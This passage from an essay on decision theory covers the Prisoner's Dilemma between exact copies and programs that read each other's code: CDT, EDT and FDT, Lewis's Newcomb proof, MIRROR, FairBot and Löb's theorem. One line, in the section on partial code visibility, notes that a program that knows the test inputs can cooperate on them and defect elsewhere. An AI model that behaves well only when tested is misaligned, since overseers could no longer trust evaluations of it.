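| CDT | p | p | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| EDT | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Soares and Fallenstein explain the contrast with two diagrams. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from each player's move to the payoff, but no arrow joins the moves, so changing one does not change the other. In the other diagram, arrows run from a single algorithm to both moves, so changing what the algorithm selects changes both.

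These recommendations do not require the twin to be a perfect copy. If her move matches the agent's 99 percent of the time, an evidential reasoner values cooperating at $990,000 and defecting at $11,000. A functional reasoner gets the same figures if the mismatches come from occasional errors in running the shared procedure. A causal reasoner still finds defecting $1,000 better.

### The case for defecting

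Lewis would defect even against a perfect replica, because he would always get a thousand dollars more than if he had cooperated. Their close likeness lets him predict the other prisoner's choice but not change it.

An argument about Newcomb's problem strengthens the case for defecting. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines a friend who can see inside the opaque box, an idea he takes from Gary Drescher. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would say that taking both boxes pays more. Similarly, a friend who had watched the twin choose would tell the agent that she does better by defecting, whatever the twin chose. The agent can work this out without asking, and it seems odd for her to ignore advice that she knows any better-informed friend would give. Someone who favours cooperating can reply that the friend is holding the twin's move fixed while varying the agent's,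 which is the step in dispute.

Supporters of CDT also compare cooperation with a case where acting on a correlation looks foolish. In a story by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and almost always gives them a fatal cancer. Giving up smoking would be good news, because it suggests that a person doesn't have the lesion, but it could not remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares report an argument by Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) that a rational person must treat this case and Newcomb's problem alike. If it is irrational to give up smoking for the sake of good news, it is also irrational to leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's transparent box or to forgo the thousand dollars gained by defecting against a twin.

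### Why the cooperators end up richer

Two agents who follow CDT's advice get $1,000 each, while two who cooperate get $1,000,000 each. Many people consider this reason enough to reject CDT.

Carlsmith also objects to the numbers in the causal calculation. An agent who thinks her twin is 99 percent likely to defect values cooperating at $10,000. But if she cooperates with an exact copy she will get $1,000,000, so she is basing her decision on a payoff she should not expect. A causal theorist can reply that the figure is meant for comparing the two moves, not for forecasting her payoff, and that defecting pays $1,000 more however likely the twin is to defect.

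According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher James Joyce says that one-boxers are richer because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Carlsmith, who disagrees with this view, explains that people who take both boxes usually choose between nothing and $1,000, and they take the $1,000. People who take one box usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they take the smaller sum. Similarly, an agent who defects against a defecting twin has done as well as she could, while one who cooperates with a cooperating twin could have had another $1,000. On this view, the cooperator is richer because of what her twin did, not because she chose well.

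Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. For example, a predictor could pay only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make this a good way to decide. Newcomb's problem is different because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

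They have not managed to define fairness precisely, and one difficulty involves copies. Suppose an organiser keeps a copy of a particular agent and punishes anyone who makes the same move as the copy. That agent will always lose, although others may win. The game seems unfair to the agent, even though the organiser punishes a move and not a way of reasoning.

The charge of rewarding irrationality is less convincing when the opponent is a twin, because no predictor is handing out prizes. But the point about unequal options does not depend on a predictor. Neal (2026) uses it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* to defend defection between ordinary people. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each leave in place a $1,000,000 payment to the other or replace it with $1,000 for herself. If an organiser pairs such people at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely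 to meet a cooperator, so defectors average $1,000 more.

Neal grants that cooperators can do better on average if people only meet members of their own group and the groups cooperate at different rates. For example, there could be two large groups of equal size, with 90 percent cooperating in one and 10 percent in the other.

| Group | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent cooperate | $900,000 | $901,000 |
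| 10 percent cooperate | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Both groups together | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Cooperators do far better overall because most of them belong to the generous group, but within each group defectors do better. Neal concludes that Alice should defect, because she cannot choose her group.

This argument is strong for ordinary people but applies less well to exact copies. Each pair of copies is in effect its own group, in which either both cooperate or both defect, so no defector ever does better than a cooperator in the same group. A causal theorist can still say that a lone defector *would* do better, but can't point to an actual case as evidence.

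### How functional differs from evidential decision theory

FDT and EDT both advise cooperating with a twin, but they disagree when an act is evidence about something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a woman who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether there are termites and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay.

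An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays because, given the letter, she has termites if and only if she refuses. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and a predictor who knows how she reasons can take her money whenever her house is sound. Causal and functional reasoners both refuse. The functional reasoner thinks that her procedure's output affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. FDT therefore gives the same advice as EDT in the twin case and the same advice as CDT in the termite case.

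For the same reason, a functional reasoner would not always cooperate with a player whose moves match its own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators working out the same sum with two that both happen to be pink. If one calculator showed a different answer, we would expect the other to show it too, but painting one green would not change the other's colour. If two players' moves matched only by coincidence, like the calculators' colour, an evidential reasoner who expected the match to continue could cooperate, while a functional reasoner would defect.

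Evidential decision theory's advice also depends on what the agent expects herself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. She is almost sure she will take the $1, and thinks she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check. She therefore takes the $1. An evidential reasoner could defect against her twin for the same reason. Suppose she is nearly certain that both of them will defect, and believes that only a fault in her own brain could make her cooperate. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would still expect her twin to defect, so she expects to get nothing by cooperating and defects. A functional reasoner avoids this because she considers what would happen if the procedure they share gave a different output, rather than if one of them had a fault.

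Supporters of EDT can answer some of these cases with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that a would-be smoker can notice her own craving. Once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so EDT permits it. However, the same defence might undermine cooperation with a twin. If the twins match because they share an inclination, a player who has noticed hers may learn nothing more about her twin from her own move.

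Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's answer that the players may share a process of deliberation as well as an initial inclination. A player cannot know where that process will end until she has decided, so she still learns something new about the other player by deciding. This fits an exact copy very well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence deals with the smoking case, and they now think philosophers should abandon that case. But the defence does not help with the termite letter, where an evidential reasoner pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

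### What would follow from another output

FDT has a serious gap too, because it relies on supposing that a procedure gives an output it cannot give. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so if that output is "defect", supposing it to be "cooperate" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible and have no agreed account of what would be true if one held. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. To calculate an output's value, the agent needs a map of everything that would change with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to work out causal maps from observation and experiment, but nobody has a similar method for maps that also include logical dependence.

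Soares and Fallenstein discuss a formal method that ranks a program's options by searching for proofs of statements like "If the program picks this option, it gets that payoff." They show that the method can go wrong because, in logic, a false supposition implies anything. Suppose the program can choose High for 3, Medium for 2 or Low for 1, but its code always chooses Low. The method can prove that the program does not choose Medium, so it can also prove that choosing Medium would bring the top payoff of 3, and it may recommend Medium. The method avoids this particular mistake when it evaluates its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein do not regard it as a satisfactory theory.

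A commenter on Carlsmith's essay applies the problem to twins who have both defected. Given the set-up, one can prove that if one twin had cooperated, the other would have too. But since the program was always going to defect, one can also prove that the other would have defected even then. The commenter concludes that mutual cooperation was no more possible than a mismatch.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people handle such suppositions well in practice. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that the conjecture could not have been false. This is a fair comparison for an agent who is still deliberating, since she does not yet know her procedure's output. It is less helpful for explaining what a twin should have done once everyone knows the output. Asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure does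 not help either, because she would have to suppose that her twin behaved as if using it too, which raises the same problem.

CDT also relies on an odd supposition when the copies are exact. To conclude that defecting pays $1,000 more, the agent must imagine her own move changing while her twin's stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a calculator works perfectly and gives 3,159 for the sum above. For that reason, they deny that dominance is a neutral test. Which option dominates depends on what is held fixed, and each theory has its own rule for that. The twins' moves could differ if one machine developed a fault, but then only one of the two players would still be running the procedure correctly.

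An exact copy is the easiest case for FDT because, by stipulation, one procedure produces both moves. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, or work out what depends on its own algorithm when the opponent has only a rough model of it. Most human opponents have only a rough model of the agent, and FDT does not yet give a definite answer for how to play against them.

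### What control over a copy could mean

Some philosophers have tried to say what sort of power an agent has over its copy. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, applies his notion of quasi-causing to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, he sits opposite a computer that replicates him and his surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. Each has buttons marked CONFESS and DON'T. He will get a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if neither does. He has tested the replica by waving his arms and biting his tongue, and it did the same every time. He thinks he should press DON'T.

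To show what is wrong with the dominance argument, Leslie replaces the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to imitate him. Leslie's move now causes the actor's, apart from a small chance that the actor makes a mistake. Confessing would be foolish, because the actor would almost certainly confess too, even though a table of the four outcomes still seems to show that confessing earns a thousand minutes more whatever the actor does. Leslie thinks the argument fails against the replica for the same reason, since quasi-causing an outcome guarantees it just as well as causing it. He would still press DON'T if random faults made the replica wrong 8 percent of the time.

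However, the actor confesses because Leslie did, whereas the replica confesses because of its own earlier states. If a fault had moved Leslie's hand to the other button, the replica would still have confessed. Leslie notes that quasi-causing, unlike causing, works in both directions, so the replica quasi-causes his move as much as he quasi-causes the replica's. A causal theorist can accept that one move guarantees the other and still deny that a decision should rest on this kind of guarantee.

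Carlsmith's example rules out faults. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it and give the two exactly the same simulated surroundings, including a whiteboard and markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. They are too far apart for even light to carry news of one choice to the other in time. Yet if the system wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own board. It could not make the two boards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so.

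Carlsmith concludes that the system controls what its copy does, but he distinguishes controlling something from changing it. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the system chooses on Friday. How the program would respond to Friday's inputs was settled on Monday. The system cannot change that fact, but by choosing on Friday it decides what the fact has been all along. He points out that the future in a deterministic world is just as settled, and we still think that people control some of it by making choices. He would therefore answer the commenter that every choice in a deterministic world has only one possible result, including choices that nobody finds puzzling.

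A causal theorist could reply that ordinary control still works through causes. A person's decision to make a sandwich helps cause the sandwich, but one copy's decision does not help cause the other's. The theorist could also use Carlsmith's comparison of the copies to the same film playing on two screens, since nothing on one screen makes anything happen on the other. The whiteboards show that the system can know what its copy will do and plan around it, but not, by themselves, that it should treat the copy's move as something it brings about.

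Small differences between the copies need not matter much. Carlsmith thinks their moves would probably stay strongly correlated if one copy had a red hat and the other a blue one. The correlation might weaken more if only one copy saw a light indicating that the other had already chosen, because some agents decide they might as well defect when they learn this.

### Not knowing which copy one is

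Neal reaches similar conclusions without giving up CDT. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate about a person only by simulating her thoughts in detail. If so, a person facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if she is the simulation. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and calculates that taking one box is $499,500 better on average. He concludes that even a causal reasoner should take one box.

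The argument assumes that the simulation wants the real person to get the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for it not to, but Carlsmith points out that the argument fails if each version cares only about itself. He also thinks it does not work for twins in general. In his example, each copy receives its own payoff, so a selfish copy gets another thousand by defecting whichever one it is, and not knowing gives it no reason to cooperate. If both copies wanted only the original to be rich, Neal's calculation would apply and CDT would advise cooperating. But they would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they would share a goal.

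### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Arguments about Newcomb's problem carry over to twins because of a proof by Lewis that a Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He describes a prisoner's situation in three statements:

1. The prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. The prisoner may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will.
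3. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the other thousand.

Someone facing Newcomb's problem can say the same about the thousand and the million, except that the million depends on a prediction that the chooser will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages. He first argues that the prediction need not come before the choice, because early timing is only a convenient way to ensure that the choice cannot affect it. He then argues that no one has to make a prediction at all, because a machine could pay out the million according to the result of some process that *would* justify one.

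One such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and make the million depend on whether the replica leaves its thousand. The other prisoner is also a replica of sorts, in a replica of the same situation, so making the million depend on the other prisoner is a special case of making it depend on a predictive process. With Lewis's payoffs, EDT and CDT disagree even if the replica predicts the chooser's decision only slightly better than chance.

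If the proof works, anyone who cooperates with a twin but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem needs to find a relevant difference between the two problems. Lewis thought that cooperating with a twin and taking only one box express the same opinion, and that defecting and taking both boxes express the opposite one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma matches Newcomb's problem exactly only when defecting adds the same amount whatever the other player does, as in Lewis's payoffs and the standard example. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the amount in the transparent box would have to depend on the other player's move.

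### Objections to Lewis's proof

The philosopher Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Two prisoners may have no reason to think their choices are linked, and then EDT and CDT both advise defecting. Lewis had already allowed for such cases, though he thought one could still call them versions of Newcomb's problem because they share its structure. The objection limits how many real dilemmas raise Newcomb's puzzle, but it does not apply to exact copies, whose choices are certain to match.

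By contrast, Bermúdez's objection is strongest when the copy is exact, because he argues that players who are sure of matching are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes rejects this objection. Neal responds to a later version, in which Bermúdez says that a player in a strategic game by definition knows nothing about the other's choice. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, because it neither settles what Alice and Sue should do nor shows that CDT and EDT agree.

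The comparison with Newcomb's problem still holds even if Bermúdez is right about certainty. Someone who faces a perfect predictor can also rule out two of the four outcomes: finding the million after taking both boxes, and finding nothing after taking one. If ruling out two outcomes means that the copies' game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, it should also mean that the game with a perfect predictor is not the usual Newcomb problem.

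Neal has a different reason for separating them. Newcomb's predictor makes a prediction about one particular person. Sue's choice may be some evidence of what Alice will do, but it is equally good evidence about any similar embezzler. Neal thinks their dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box contains the million if more than half of a population would take only one box. A person's own choice is then only slight evidence about what people like her do.

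He shows that it can be very small and still influence an evidential reasoner. Suppose Alice knows as much about people like herself as if she had watched ten of them, five of whom cooperated. If she cooperates, her estimate that Sue will cooperate rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent, and if she defects, it falls to about 45.5 percent. Cooperating is then worth nearly $90,000 more than defecting to an evidential reasoner. The advice changes only when she knows as much as if she had watched about a thousand people. If she knew exactly what share of the population cooperates, and that each person chooses independently, she would learn nothing about Sue's move from her own.

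Here the link between the players comes from Alice's ignorance about the population, so it is plausible that she should ignore that link. An exact copy's move, by contrast, is a prediction about one particular agent, and the agent's move would remain perfect evidence about the copy's move even if she knew exactly how everybody else behaves. Neal's distinction therefore does not separate a game between exact copies from Newcomb's problem. He does not claim his conclusions extend to such cases. He notes that engineers could duplicate an AI system and its surroundings perfectly, but thinks it unclear whether such a system should decide as a human should, or even whether running the duplicate would create a second conscious being.

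### Choosing a move and designing an agent

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate the question of which move a copy should make from the question of what kind of agent someone should build to play against its copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal reasoner that can modify itself, is then copied, can modify itself again, and then plays its copy in the standard example. Before the copying, it sees that whatever program it adopts will end up in both players. It will get 1 if it stays as it is, because both will defect, and 2 if it turns itself into a cooperator. By CDT's own standard, it should therefore stop following CDT.

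After the copying, causal decision theory gives the opposite advice. A causal reasoner that has not already become a cooperator now sees no reason to become one, because changing itself would no longer change the other copy. Its preferences and the game are the same as before.

| Who decides, and when | Moves the decision can cause | What CDT advises |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer writing the code that both copies will run | Both | Make it cooperate |
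| The agent, before the copying | Both | Become a cooperator |
| A programmer who can alter one copy afterwards | One | Make it defect |
| Either copy, when it plays | One | Defect |

Even a causal reasoner that modifies itself ahead of time would not become a functional reasoner. Suppose someone copies it on Monday and it rewrites itself on Tuesday. It will make itself cooperate with copies made after the rewrite, because its new program will cause their moves. It will have no such reason to cooperate with Monday's copy, even if that copy could also rewrite itself on Tuesday and reasoned in the same way.

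Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of rational choice should recommend its own use, and that CDT fails this test. They also argue that parents should be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want, and it would be strange if she had to be irrational to get more of what she wants. Some causal theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that a rational agent's plans and later choices can conflict.

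The advantages of being a certain kind of agent do not settle what it is rational to do. Carlsmith gives the example of a powerful being who offers millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. It might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. A causal theorist can therefore build a pair of cooperating programs, collect the higher payoff, and maintain that each program makes the wrong move. Carlsmith himself thinks the reason for cooperating is equally good after the copying, because a copy that is about to choose can still see that the other will do the same. His case for cooperating therefore does not rest on the benefits of committing in advance.

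## Programs that recognise their own copy

In the cases so far, neither copy could see the other before moving. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, changing one program can cause the other to respond differently. Even a causal decision theorist may then have a reason to write a program that cooperates.

In a game between programs, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move, and the players receive the usual payoffs for those two moves. Because a program is both a set of instructions and a piece of text, another program can either run it or read it. In Axelrod's tournaments, by contrast, programs received only their opponents' past moves.

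Howard credits the idea to Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole text as a single number, so anyone who saw a player's number could work out that player's entire program. Binmore still considered cooperation irrational, but he thought a rational player should be able to cope with opponents who reason differently from it and take advantage of their mistakes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes him giving this reason for the proposal.

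Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, in 1988, independently described a program that cooperates with its copy and never with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

### Why simulating the opponent fails

A program can choose its move by first running its opponent's code to simulate what the opponent will do. If the opponent is a copy, neither program ever reaches a move, because the first begins by simulating the second, which begins by simulating the first, and so on. The method does work against an opponent that ignores its input.

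Howard therefore requires every program to answer within a fixed number of steps. This ensures that the programs stop, but a program still cannot finish simulating a copy that uses up the same number of steps, so it has to fall back on some default move.

Simulation can work when one player has a faster computer. Howard imagines a fast program that forecasts a slower opponent's move and then plays the same move. The slower program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and Howard compares this choice to Newcomb's problem. If the rules only require programs to stop eventually, a program can simulate its opponent for any chosen number of steps, but some other program will always run longer, so no program can forecast all the others. A program is also never faster than its own copy.

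### How a program can check its own text

Howard avoids the regress with a program he calls MIRROR. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It never runs the opponent's code, so it always reaches an answer. (Later writers call the same kind of program CliqueBot or IsMeBot.)

To make the comparison, MIRROR seems to need a complete copy of its own text inside itself, but that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard avoids this by dividing the text into two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words, then that the rest consists of the same words in quotation marks. Because it uses the same quotation for both checks, the quotation does not need to contain another.

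Howard gives a working version in BASIC. The first 18 of its 37 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the data twice. On the first pass, it compares the data with the opponent's first 18 lines. On the second, it puts the word "DATA" in front of each line and compares the results with the opponent's next 18 lines. If any line doesn't match, it reports that the opponent is a different program.

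Howard shows the advantage of this by imagining a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect. Each program plays the other nine once, with the payoffs of the standard example. A defector gets 1 from every match, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

MIRROR's lead over the defectors grows with the number of copies. A lone MIRROR program among defectors would score the same as they do, and each further copy would add one point to the lead. Adding programs that always cooperate would not change the lead, because MIRROR and the defectors would both score 3 points against each of them.

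However, MIRROR is not the best program against every possible opponent, because someone could write a program that cooperates with everyone except MIRROR. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program that reads its opponent's code can reward or punish any feature of that code, so no program does best against all others.

### Why a pair of MIRROR programs is an equilibrium

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own program. If both players submit MIRROR, each gets 2. If one of them submits any other text, the opponent's MIRROR detects the difference and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair of MIRROR programs is therefore an equilibrium.

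The table shows a player's payoff when the only choices are MIRROR and a program that always defects.

| | Opponent submits MIRROR | Opponent submits a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Player submits MIRROR | 2 | 1 |
| Player submits a defector | 1 | 1 |

Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 against such a program. Letting the programs read each other therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing the one where both defect.

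Letting programs compare texts also creates many other equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a theorem of Tennenholtz's that says, roughly, that such programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least the minimum the other can hold it to, which is 1 in the standard example. Suppose one program always cooperates with a particular partner, the partner cooperates with it 60 percent of the time, and each defects against any other text. The first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4, and neither can gain by switching programs. So mutual cooperation being an equilibrium does not by itself explain why players would choose it over less equal arrangements.

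### What the equilibrium proves

The opponent's program reads whatever text a player submits and responds to it. A causal reasoner who expects her opponent to submit MIRROR should therefore submit it too, because doing so will cause the opponent's program to cooperate. This argument does not use the claim "If I chose otherwise, so would my copy."

Programs do not have to be alike to cooperate. Howard notes that someone could write two different programs, P and Q, which recognise and cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Cooperation depends on each program being able to detect the text it checks for, whether or not that text is its own.

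The result does not change the original game, where players choose moves, defecting dominates cooperating, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The players in Howard's tournament choose programs instead, and no program dominates the rest. Howard says that his model makes Rapoport's strange argument "completely clear", but the model supports cooperation for a different reason. Rapoport's players expect to make the same move because they are alike, whereas MIRROR cooperates only after checking that its opponent is a copy, which a player in a sealed room cannot do.

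A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) shows how cooperation can depend on detection. If each player can always make its program play a different move without changing what the opponent's program observes, and nobody picks a program at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

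### The cost of an extra space

MIRROR detects differences that don't affect how a program plays. Howard points out that adding a few spaces to one of its lines, and to the matching line of data, creates a version that recognises its own exact copies but not the original. The two versions would defect against each other even though they work in the same way. In his tournament, if three of the five MIRROR programs used one spacing and two used another, the three would score 11 each and the two would score 10, down from 13. If all five used different spacing, each would score 9, the same as the defectors.

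Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, objects that adding a harmless comment to the code, or translating it into another programming language, would also stop MIRROR from recognising its copy. Players who want to use MIRROR must therefore agree on an exact text in advance, or happen to write the same one. Two exact copies working from the same information would write the same text, but two people who merely had the same idea probably would not.

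A programmer could give MIRROR a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that she would then have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation. The economist Nakayama extended Howard's idea to a "kinship-recognizing" program, which can cooperate with similar programs as well as identical ones. A more general solution is to work out what the opponent's code will do, regardless of how it looks.

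### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Since programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers, one can use these axioms to prove facts about what programs do. As long as everything provable from the axioms is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there will be no proof that a defector cooperates.

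It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets its copy. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrongly or gave an invalid argument. In fact the two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The argument runs as follows:

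1. Let S be the statement "Both FairBots cooperate."
2. If S has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so S will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the axioms can prove the statement "If S has a proof, then S is true."
4. According to a theorem by the logician M. H. Löb, whenever the axioms prove a statement of that form, they also prove S itself.
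5. So S has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Löb's theorem shows that the axioms can prove "If S has a proof, then S is true" only when they can also prove S, although it may seem that this should be easy to prove for any S, including false ones.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then S is true." Suppose that L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so we can also prove from the axioms that L has one. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of S, and by step 3, S is true. We have therefore shown that if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L says, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true. We can carry out this whole argument using only the axioms.

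The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues also prove the result for two separate versions of FairBot. Each version cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, which is enough to apply Löb's theorem to the statement that both cooperate. Two FairBots will therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

The argument also doesn't depend on cooperation being better for the players. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that does the reverse of FairBot, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program defects against its own copy. The same reasoning applies with the two moves exchanged because neither program's code refers to the payoffs.

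### Limits on the search

FairBot, as described so far, is impractical because it could search for ever if no proof exists. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two copies of this limited FairBot cooperate when k is large enough. Other pairs of programs also cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within a suitable limit.

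Nobody has established how large the limit k has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two simple programs and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof-checking software Lean to verify that the limited programs cooperate with their copies, but only for sufficiently large limits.

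Some other pairings remain unresolved because a program may need to prove that its opponent's search will fail. Finding no proof within k characters is different from proving, within k characters, that none exists. FairBot's match against itself avoids this problem because it only requires a search to succeed.

Critch also uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory. He imagines two computers in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment. What one computer prints has no effect on the other, so a causal reasoner might say that each would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that this would be logically incoherent, since the other computer cooperates only because it has proved that its opponent will cooperate.

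A causal theorist can again distinguish the choice of a program from the move the program makes. Submitting FairBot makes the opponent cooperate, but once the opponent has finished reading FairBot's code, a fault that changed only FairBot's output from cooperate to defect would still raise its player's payoff from 2 to 3.

### Later improvements

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could safely have got 3 by defecting. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot pass this test, but an unconditional cooperator fails it.

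The second proof needs the extra assumption that the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that a defector cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with anyone. PrudentBot has to rule this out to prove that FairBot defects against a defector.

Cooper and colleagues point out that proofs may also be hard or impossible to find if the opponent is something like a large neural network. They therefore return to simulation, using a program that Oesterheld introduced in 2019. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When it meets its own copy, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting another, and every program in the chain copies that move. If the chance of cooperating immediately is 5 percent, a chain contains 20 runs on average.

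This small chance makes the program slightly exploitable. In the standard example, a defector would average 1.1 against it, much less than the 2 available from cooperating. Cooperating remains the best reply as long as the chance is no more than one half. With three players the method can fail, because each program has two others to simulate and the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving the programs a shared series of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go.

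The table compares the four approaches.

| Program | What makes it cooperate | Against a reformatted copy | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | An identical text | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | A proof that the opponent cooperates with it | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | The same proof, and a proof that the opponent defects against a defector | Cooperates | Defects |
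| Oesterheld's simulator | Cooperation in the simulation, or a small random chance | Cooperates | Cooperates |

These repairs would be of little use to players if each repaired program worked only with its own kind. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that FairBot, his simulator and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, and that each pair is an equilibrium. MIRROR is incompatible with all of them.

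### When programs see only part of the code

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and even the limited searches might take impractically long.

Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when the exchange is imperfect. In their model, a program receives only the probability that it is facing each of eight programs. It cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program that it would cooperate with if it could identify it. They then simulate populations in which programs that score above average become more common.

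When the programs could identify their opponents with certainty, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In a version with ten programs, 97.5 percent did. Giving the programs less information generally reduced cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges where they already had very little.

Testing an opponent can give partial information, but it works only if the real game looks like a test. A player that knows which inputs the tests cover can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others.

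## How people and language models play against twins and copies

People cannot read each other's code, so a player who wants to cooperate only with someone like herself has to judge how alike they are without seeing how the other player decides. Hofstadter's friends had little more than his word that they were alike. The evidence of likeness is stronger for identical twins, and stronger still for two runs of the same language model. In all three cases, it is much easier to count how often players cooperate than to find out why.

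### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate and was dismayed when fourteen of the twenty defected. In his letter, he had called them all about equally bright and asked them not to consult anyone. He had not asked them to decide by reasoning alone or told them that everyone else would do so, and he later wished he had. The symmetry argument starts from the premise that the players know each other to be rational, which he had not told his friends.

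The cooperators he quotes had other reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting. For someone with those feelings, the dollar amounts are not the payoffs, and the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan decided by flipping a coin.

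Some of the defectors did think about how alike they all were. Scott Buresh considered himself typical but still treated the others' choices as fixed. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner defected and expected the others to do the same. The logician Raymond Smullyan, who heard about the puzzle from Hofstadter, insisted that he would defect even against his twin or clone, although he wavered about his mirror image.

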